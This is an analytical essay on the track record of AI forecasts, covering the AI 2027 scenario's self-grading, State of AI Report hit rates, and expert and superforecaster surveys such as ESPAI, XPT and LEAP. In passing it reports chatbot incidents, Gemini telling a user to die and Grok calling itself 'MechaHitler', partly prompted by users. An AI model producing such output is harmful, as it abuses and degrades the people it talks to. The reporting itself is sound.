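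An invented example shows how this can produce a very low grade. A team believes that uplift is 1.3x and predicts that it will be 1.6x in a year. By the end of that year, the team has learned that the true starting value was 1.05x, and it estimates that uplift is now 1.35x. Uplift has risen by 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the old starting value it has risen by only 0.05. The multiplier is therefore 0.05 / 0.3, or about 0.17.

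Kokotajlo described the real case similarly, saying that the line had about the expected slope but started lower. He thought the team was being harsh on itself. The low grade still reflects a real error, because uplift that starts lower will take longer to reach any given level. But it doesn't mean that AI's help is growing at 17% of the predicted rate. Separate grades for the starting value and the growth since then would have prevented this misreading.

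Even the corrected figures are educated guesses. An Anthropic survey of its technical staff found a median coding uplift of 2x. That would imply a much smaller uplift for research as a whole, because researchers also have to wait for computing power to run experiments. One reader of the grading pointed out that individual users reported speed-ups from 30% to 700% in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6.

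### How the grade changed during 2026

The team's estimate rose to about 75% in July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it included and how it averaged them. Some of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the team had also changed its method. It removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and the late-2025 compute figures. It also began to estimate uplift separately for public models and internal company models, and it left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data.

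Removing old predictions makes sense for a team that wants to know how fast AI is moving now, because a benchmark prediction for mid-2025 will keep its low grade even if progress later speeds up. But a track record has to include old misses, such as the slower-than-predicted progress on SWE-bench Verified. The team could publish both a current estimate of the pace and a permanent list of grades.

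By August, the team's largest error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in people's minds. The survey question the team had chosen showed no increase, although the team thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier and wondered whether it should have picked a better measure. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post, one reader argued that the prediction was wrong about AI's actual prominence as well as on the survey question. He trusted the survey over the team's impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. A team member agreed that someone with no other evidence should trust the survey.

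The same discussion produced a better reason to treat salience separately, which the reader accepted. AI doesn't become more capable because the public notices it, so public attention is relevant to whether the scenario was accurate but not to when a takeoff will happen. It would be fair for the team to drop the metric from its estimate of future pace while keeping it in the track record. Dropping it from both would remove the team's worst miss after seeing the result.

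Kokotajlo gave the grading little weight in his own forecast. A 75% pace implied an automated coder in mid-2027, but he moved his date only one month earlier in response. This caution is reasonable, because the grades so far cover the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, and a scenario can be right about revenue and compute in 2025 but wrong about everything that follows automation. The team expected it to be hard to know by the end of 2026 whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

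### Grading descriptive text

The team also commented on the sentences in the scenario's 2025 text that it had not graded numerically. Some were easy to check, such as the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito, and that these agents would struggle to attract users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and the team noted that such agents did struggle to find widespread use.

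Other passages contain several claims. One describes coding agents that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, make substantial changes on their own, and sometimes save people days of work. The team doubted that people used the agents much through Slack or Teams but thought the spirit of the prediction was correct. If the team had graded each claim separately, readers would have seen a probable miss alongside the hits.

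Some correct predictions also deserve more credit than others. The scenario describes companies training their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour. The team acknowledged that this was already true when it published, so anyone who assumed no change would have got it right. The size of the leading company's lead was more uncertain, and the team's prediction was clearly wrong. The scenario gives the company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the team put the real lead at zero to two months.

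Footnotes can matter as much as the main text when a team grades its predictions. In its scenario, the team predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as one in which Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behaviour that users didn't encourage, and users had prompted some but not all of what Grok wrote. The team called the incident a potential counterexample and left the verdict open, which is better than forcing a yes or no.

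Vague wording also lets quite different evidence support the same verdict. In the scenario, the best Chinese models in mid-2026 are about six months behind the best American ones. The August post on the team's blog puts the actual gap at about seven months, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts it at about four, yet both call the prediction basically right. They may well be correct, but readers can't tell what gap would have counted as wrong. Giving a range in the original prediction, such as "between four and eight months", would have settled this.

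The team considered the scenario's wider account of China in mid-2026 more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made a great effort to obtain more compute. The team still thought the scenario's claim that China has about 12% of the world's AI compute was reasonable. But it admitted that it didn't have a good sense of the real figure, so "not enough data" would have been a more accurate grade.

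One reader pointed out a prediction that the team had overlooked when grading its scenario. The reader had understood from the scenario that the leading company would use its best model internally for at least four months before releasing it, but the real delay seemed to be about one month. A team member agreed and called the omission an oversight. If the team had made a numbered list of every claim when the scenario came out, the omission would have been obvious.

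### Hits, misses and partials

The annual State of AI Report (2026) uses a simpler method. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a short justification. Predictions keep their original wording. Of the 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

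A partial is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition. The authors report a strict hit rate, in which partials count as misses, and a second rate that gives them half credit. Treating them as hits shows how much depends on this choice:

| Treatment of partials | All 69 predictions | The 10 from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% | 20% |
| Half credit | 57% | 45% |
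| Count as hits | 67% | 70% |

Half of the 2025 edition's predictions were graded as partials, so its record could be much worse than the overall record or slightly better, depending on how partials are counted. One partial was the prediction that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. According to State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026), opposition did become a major campaign issue, but the team graded the prediction before the November vote. They should have waited for the results.

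The hit rate is stricter about late events than the pace-of-progress multiplier. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, and kept that grade after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. The deadline was one year and the event took about four, so the multiplier would be about 0.25. A company deciding what to do in 2019 needed the stricter grade, but the multiplier is more useful to someone studying the team's grasp of long-term trends. The multiplier can't be given a final value for an event that never happens, because there is no arrival date.

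Breaking the record down by topic produces very small groups. In the July 2026 analysis, investment predictions scored 38% with half credit and industry predictions 75%. But there were only four investment predictions, and changing one miss to a hit would have raised their score to 63%.

The predictions have no probabilities, so their hit rate cannot show calibration. Two forecasters could have made these same 69 predictions, one giving each a 48% chance and the other giving each a 90% chance. With partials counted as misses, both would have a hit rate of 48%. The first forecaster's probabilities would match how often the events happened, with an average Brier score of 0.25, while the second would be badly overconfident and score 0.43.

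It also isn't clear whether a 48% hit rate is impressive. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A 48% hit rate is excellent if informed people at the time would have given those events a 15% chance, but poor if they would have given them 60%. Judging it requires probabilities from the time, whether the team's own or someone else's.

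The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine new predictions, including one that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents. Adding a probability to that prediction, such as 35%, would take almost no time and would let readers score it. People can vote on the predictions on the site, but a share of votes is not a probability.

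AI 2027 has the same limitation, and outsiders have partly made up for it. A user of the prediction-market site Manifold turned some of the scenario's claims into questions that anyone can bet on. An undated copy of the market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, shows a 70% chance that the leading company will have $45 billion of revenue in 2026 and a 9% chance that the Chinese government will nationalise AI research. These probabilities can be given Brier scores, but the scores would measure the bettors' calibration rather than the team's.

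### Self-grading and outside grading

A team that grades itself knows what it meant by its predictions and has the original data. It can also explain an error that outsiders might never find, as the AI Futures Project did with its time-horizon graph. The State of AI Report acknowledges that it may be generous on close calls and tells readers to be suspicious of its partial grades. The AI Futures Project's numerical grades show little sign of generosity, since the team picked the lower average and kept its harsh grade for uplift. Its verdicts on descriptive text are more concerning, because it sometimes credited the spirit of a prediction when a detail was wrong.

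Outside graders can give a team's predictions a higher score than the team does. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". About six months had passed since the scenario's publication, so this amounts to a multiplier of roughly 83%, well above the team's later 65%. The two assessments covered different periods and predictions, so neither refutes the other. Graders should report the multiplier as well as the delay, because "one month behind" sounds much closer to the scenario than "83% of the pace", and a lag that keeps growing at that rate would reach about four months after two years.

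Outsiders can also improve how forecasts are graded. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast, a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also specifies in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so critics know what to look for and it is harder to defend an old verdict by reinterpreting new evidence.

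Forecasters working alone can also benefit from grading their own predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviewed ten qualitative predictions she had made for the year, with five months still to go. She had concluded that her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Early grading is also biased against predictions that something will not happen by a deadline, because until the deadline passes they can only be proved wrong.

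For a small team, the best arrangement is to share the grading with outsiders. The team lists its claims, starting values and sources when it publishes. After the deadline, two outsiders with different views on AI grade the list separately, without seeing the team's verdicts, and the team then adds its own grades and explanations. Where the graders disagree, the team should publish all the grades and recalculate the headline result using each set.

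## How accurate surveyed forecasters and experts have been

Survey respondents also build track records, and outsiders can now check four sets of their forecasts about AI. AI Digest's readers made forecasts for 2025. Superforecasters and specialists took part in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. ESPAI respondents estimated in 2016, and again in 2022, when AI would reach specific milestones. LEAP's panel forecast a couple of questions that have since resolved or nearly resolved. Most of these groups underestimated AI progress, though not on every measure.

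### One year ahead: the AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 people around the end of 2024, mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, much earlier than the 2047 date from ESPAI's 2023 round, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey therefore shows how well a young, worried and self-selected group forecasts, and is only weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

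The table gives the median forecasts and the outcomes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. Respondents could also give an 80% range, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
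| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

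The median was almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. Across all five, 81% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that good calibration requires. This is encouraging, but it is based on only five outcomes, and fewer than half of the respondents gave a range.

The FrontierMath forecast also looks better than it was, because two errors partly cancelled out. People who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model had a median about 30% below the eventual score, and those who answered afterwards had a median about 10% above it. The starting value of 24% is also hard to compare with the outcome, because it came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7%. Knowing the benchmark well did not guarantee a better forecast. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, yet the Epoch AI post's writer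 had predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50%.

Among the tests, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Epoch AI found in the few dozen written explanations that some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The same suspicion may have lowered forecasts for OpenAI's risk rating on biological and chemical weapons, but Epoch AI thinks the larger mistake there was underestimating how much AI could help non-experts. A model qualified for OpenAI's high rating if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic training.

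Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half. Few seem to have misread the question, which asked for annualised revenue. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualised figures and only two clearly used the full year's total. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew to about 4.8 times Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024. Even Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third on the leaderboard, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about test scores and "much too bearish" about revenue.

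Public concern, by contrast, rose much less than respondents expected. Many of them seem to have picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought.

The AI Futures Project reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. These are good results for a small team, but the list includes only staff who agreed to be named. Although all three had expected faster progress than occurred on at least one test, they gained by forecasting Cybench and public concern better than the crowd. Eli Lifland also took part but stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method.

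People who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as everyone else. On the five tests, those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 and everyone else averaged 0.059, on a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The comparison is limited, however, because 90% of all respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so it was mostly between people who expected it very soon and people who expected it fairly soon.

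AI Digest does not appear to have published interim results for its 2026 survey, whose questions resolve at the end of the year.

### Three years ahead: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

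AI results badly surprised both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The tests covered competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). At the Olympiad, AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

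| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of progress at least as fast as what occurred, unbiased forecasters would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups averaged well below that, and the superforecasters were much further below it than the experts. But there were only four questions, and one unexpected development, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain the low figures on all four.

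Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. On all of these questions the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This suggests that the experts did better on AI more because they were optimistic about new technology in general than because they had special insight into AI.

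Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to about the third percentile.

The typical participant still failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The no-change rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

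The four AI outcomes are therefore better evidence than the overall tie for choosing between experts and superforecasters on AI. They favour the experts, but neither group's 2022 forecasts predicted the next three years well.

The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

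### Six years ahead: ESPAI's milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high school essay or winning at poker. Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the 352 respondents' median answers. He used the version of the question that asked for the years in which each task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

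Outsiders can't observe whether a laboratory could have built a system within a year, so Levermore checked whether any AI had publicly achieved each milestone by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He compared the results with the researchers' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that ten milestones had been achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about nine.

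Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then stretched or shrank every forecast to see whether the researchers would have done better by being more cautious or more excited:

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Each milestone takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Each milestone takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Each milestone comes 1.2 times as fast | 0.24 |
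| Each milestone comes 1.5 times as fast | 0.29 |

The actual forecasts scored best, so the researchers got the overall pace about right, which is impressive for forecasts made in 2016.

The researchers were less good at telling which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that ten of the 32 would happen could have given each a 31% chance and scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore found some skill here, because randomly reassigning the forecasts among the milestones produced a worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one random assignment, and its score was worse than the average of 0.27 that his rounded probabilities give over all possible assignments. About one assignment in nine does as well as the researchers did, so their score is only modest evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest.

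Levermore was harsh on the researchers in rounding each forecast down to the nearest probability they had given. For example, they gave AI a 10% chance of writing a simple sorting program by the third year and a 50% chance by the tenth. He counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, though a straight line between the two points gives 24%.

The result also depends on a few disputed verdicts. An earlier copy of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gives a score of 0.19. Levermore ruled that AI could not yet earn high marks for a high school essay, and the opposite ruling would have raised the score from 0.21 to about 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time.

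Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts separately and did count the essay. He compared each milestone with its median date and found six forecasts too early and six too late. Only one outcome was outside the researchers' 90% limit. They had been very confident that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by then, and it hadn't.

Alexander's opinion of the experts changed when he looked at the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions after some of the milestones had already been reached. The program Pluribus beat leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Alexander judged that AI could write the sorting program in 2021, but respondents expected this in 2025.

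One defence is that the question confused respondents, since a researcher who sees a task on a survey about the future may reasonably assume that it remains unsolved and that she has misunderstood what it involves. Alexander answered this well by pointing to five more milestones that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT achieved when it came out about three months after the survey closed. Nobody could have thought those were trick questions, yet the median forecasts for them were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years. The definition of "feasible" makes the errors look worse, because a leading laboratory was clearly less than a year from building such a system when respondents answered.

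His overall tally for 2022 is less fair. He counted nine milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and none that came later, but he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. The size of the misses is better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If all 32 milestones had a chance just under 10%, about three would be expected to happen that soon. One product accounts for five of the nine, so the eight surprises are less remarkable than if they had been unrelated, but the result is still poor.

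Alexander's explanation is that many respondents were describing how hard a task sounded, so a task that sounded fairly hard would get an answer of five or ten years in either 2016 or 2022. The median forecast date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. It would have moved six years if respondents had given the same number of years each time, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. If he is right, the 2016 group did well partly because AI happened to advance at the speed their usual answers implied.

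The evidence fits that explanation fairly well. In the 2022 survey, the order in which experts expected AI to master tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. This doesn't mean the 2016 result was pure luck, since Levermore's scoring would have detected a group that was wrong about the pace by half. Grading the forecasts again at the end of 2026 would help settle the matter, because 15 of the 32 milestones had a median date of 2026 in the first survey. By Levermore's count, six of those 15 had already happened by early 2023.

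### The first results from LEAP

LEAP's panellists began forecasting in 2025, so they could have learned from the surprises of the previous three years. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a score of 33%. The 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for that year is already wrong. AI reached the 2030 figure about five years early.

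The set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model only from three to five.

Luck matters a lot on such a short test. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. The question is also about the best score by any model, and the set of problems changes, so developers have several chances at a lucky result. Forecasters should have raised their estimates to allow for this. The miss counts fully in their track record, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudged AI's programming ability.

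Five months later the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute gave 1.5 hours as the current value on 20 April 2026, and asked what the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

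That already exceeds the public's median and is about 20 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year then remaining. A correction as large as METR's in March would lower the result to about two and a half hours, but it is much more likely that a later model will pass all three medians.

The experts' forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. Kokotajlo's update earlier that month had used a doubling time of four months, which would put the horizon at about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panel seems to have expected either that the horizon would grow much more slowly than the recent trend or that METR would publish few results for new models. Either would be a defensible reason for a low forecast, but expecting slower growth is the same error that experts made in 2022.

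Two questions are too few to show that the whole panel is biased, especially since both concern programming and the institute chose to highlight them. The medians also don't show how widely the panellists disagreed. A quarter of superforecasters expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute says it looks forward to identifying the most accurate panellists and seeing what they believe about other topics.

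### From short-run accuracy to long-run credibility

The institute's plan assumes that people who forecast the next year well can also be trusted about the more distant future. Levermore offers some general support, citing evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but he found no evidence either way on whether it carries over from short to long periods. An analysis of Metaculus' AI Progress Tournament, published by Coefficient Giving, found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, though two years ahead is still far short of 2047.

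A better argument for the inference from short-run results to long-run forecasts is that long-run forecasts often depend on a belief about the current pace of progress, which short-run questions can show to be false. This argument doesn't assume a general forecasting skill. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters also gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025. If both answers came from the view that AI was advancing slowly, the medal is a reason to distrust the 1%, even though the question about Bostrom remains open. A superforecaster who thinks mathematical skill is weak evidence of general intelligence could consistently keep her answer, but she would have to explain why.

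Her reply is also the best argument against the inference, because people who disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive may expect nearly the same test scores next year. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has publicly argued that AI will take several decades to transform the economy. They disagree significantly about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. If both forecast next year's scores correctly, those scores can't be used to determine whose view of HLMI is more accurate.

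The tests leave out important parts of real AI research. RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this gap when it wrote that accurate test forecasts would "naively" suggest the world was on track for HLMI in 2030, the survey's median date. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would equally support their later dates.

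The tournament's near-zero correlations fit this objection, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. A study of 169 people would usually miss a true correlation much below 0.15. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions. If it accounted for half the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14. Most participants were also similarly accurate, and questions about carbon capture or bioweapons may not show who understands AI. The result rules out a strong link in this group, but not a modest one, or one between accuracy on AI questions and beliefs about AI.

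Metaculus forecasters have a good short-run record, but they have also publicly revised a long-run date. Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.207 on yes/no questions about AI and says that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. Alexander writes that Metaculus's estimate for an early form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose for a time, and then dropped sharply around April 2022. If the estimate he saw in 2023 was right, the one from three years earlier was off by about 25 years. Estimates from explicit models can be unstable too. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her estimate for AI that can do everything people can from 2052 to 2040. Some of these revisions were sensible responses to new evidence, but good scores on one-year questions did not make the long-run dates reliable.

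Alexander still thinks such forecasts shouldn't be ignored. People who hear that nobody knows often conclude that AI must be far away, or that it must be close, depending on what they already believed. A survey at least gives them a range of dates that someone else chose. He also argues that anyone who adjusts an expert forecast for supposed bias is replacing many people's judgement with their own quick guess. That argument is weaker when past errors have consistently gone in the same direction. The 2022 tournament, the 2022 ESPAI round and LEAP's two early results all contain forecasts that were too slow, so there is some reason to expect the next survey's short-run capability forecasts to be too slow as well. Applying the same correction to a date such as 2047 would also require assuming that test scores relate to HLMI as the respondents believed.

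The most informative questions connect the two periods. LEAP's median expert expects an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, this implies that the horizon will double about once every two and a half to three years. The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, is 2050. An eight-hour horizon in 2027 would show that the expected slowdown had not happened, but each panellist could still decide whether it affected the 2050 date. The institute could find out beforehand by asking, "If the horizon reaches eight hours by the end of 2027, what will your median date be?" If the horizon then reached eight hours, the institute could easily identify panellists who had said they would change their dates but did not.

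## Keeping questions and respondents comparable when a survey is repeated

The Forecasting Research Institute can ask the same panel a follow-up question. AI Impacts surveys a fresh sample in every round of ESPAI, so before it can conclude that researchers have changed their minds, it has to rule out that the results differ because of changes in the questions or in who answered them.

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives those for 2024:

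| Round | When people answered | Venues | Respondents analysed | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | June to August | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December | The same six | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date has moved earlier in every round, but only by a year between 2016 and 2022. The FAOL date moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. The expected wait for HLMI has shortened by more years than the date has moved. Portfolio points out that the 50% point was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. If researchers had still expected a 45-year wait in 2024, the date would have been 2069.

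### How AI Impacts runs a round

AI Impacts surveys everyone who recently published at certain venues and whose email address it can find, rather than choosing experts individually. In 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 people. Another team could apply the same rule a year later and get a comparable list. AI Digest can't do this because it recruits through a newsletter and X, and its audience changes as new people subscribe.

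The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". People who opened the questionnaire could view three pages before answering anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. The invitation also linked to earlier rounds. AI Impacts argues that the linked pages don't emphasize extinction, which is a fair reply to the worry that the links affected who took part. But the links could also affect the answers. A researcher who has just read that her colleagues said 2047 may give a date closer to 2047 than she otherwise would, and respondents in 2016 had no earlier round to read.

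AI Impacts has experimented over the years with how much to pay respondents. Raising the payment between rounds may bring in people who would have ignored the earlier offer. A team that wants to find the right amount should vary it at random within one round, so it can check whether better-paid people give different answers.

AI Impacts tests its questions by asking trial respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. If they misread a new question, the team can rewrite it, but if the question dates from 2016, the team has to choose between making it clearer and keeping the answers comparable with those from earlier surveys.

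AI Impacts also assigns questions and wordings at random. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents. In 2023, each person saw four of the 39 task questions, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Random assignment means the groups that see different wordings should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between their answers most likely comes from the wording. Each person gets the same form of timing question throughout, either with fixed years ("how likely is this within 20 years?") or with fixed probabilities ("in how many years will this be 50% likely?").

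### What wording can do to a date

Fixed years have produced later dates than fixed probabilities in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2023 they put HLMI 34 years away, against 17 years for fixed probabilities. With half the respondents in each group, a simple average is 25.5 years. Suppose that in the next round 60% of respondents get fixed years and 40% get fixed probabilities, and that everyone holds the same views as before:

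> 0.6 × 34 + 0.4 × 17 = 27.2 years

AI Impacts averages all answers, whichever form of the question respondents got, so its combined dates are comparable between rounds only while it keeps giving each form to half of the respondents. A change in that split can make high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) seem 1.7 years further away even though nobody has changed their mind.

Chance alone will rarely change the average much. If a computer assigns 1,000 people at random, the share in each group will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which moves the average by about three months. A change in the mix also couldn't plausibly explain the fall between 2022 and 2023. With a 17-year difference between the forms, the share given fixed years would have had to drop by about 76 percentage points to make the average 13 years earlier. The five-year fall between 2023 and 2024 would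 need a drop of 29 points, which is far more than an accident could produce, though a redesign could easily do so.

Comparing answers to only one form of the question is safer. Grace and colleagues did this for people who got fixed probabilities, and found that the change from 2022 to 2023 was statistically significant for both HLMI (p = 0.0001) and FAOL (p = 0.0052). These tests don't depend on the balance between the forms, but they still depend on who answered. The combined dates in the table also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this takes several judgements.

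Questions can change meaning even if nobody edits them. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the first round and by 2044 in the latest. AI Impacts also asks what pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 29% the current pace and 34% slower, while the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But AI development may have sped up between October 2023 and December 2024, so some of the new supporters of a much slower pace may want the same speed they wanted before.

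How a team summarises the answers can also exaggerate a change. AI Impacts asks for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". On the general version of this question, the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few answers change. In 2024, 51% of answers to the three versions combined were 10% or higher. If two people in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%, probably to 5%. Researchers may well have become more worried, but the doubled median is a poor measure of how much.

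### Why HLMI and FAOL are so far apart

In the 2024 survey, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are 56 years apart. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Such a gap is odd because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* offers a simple explanation: FAOL requires "not just capability but also economic deployment", which would take longer. This contradicts the definition, which is about feasibility, not adoption. Still, if specialists writing a review can read the question that way, some respondents probably did too.

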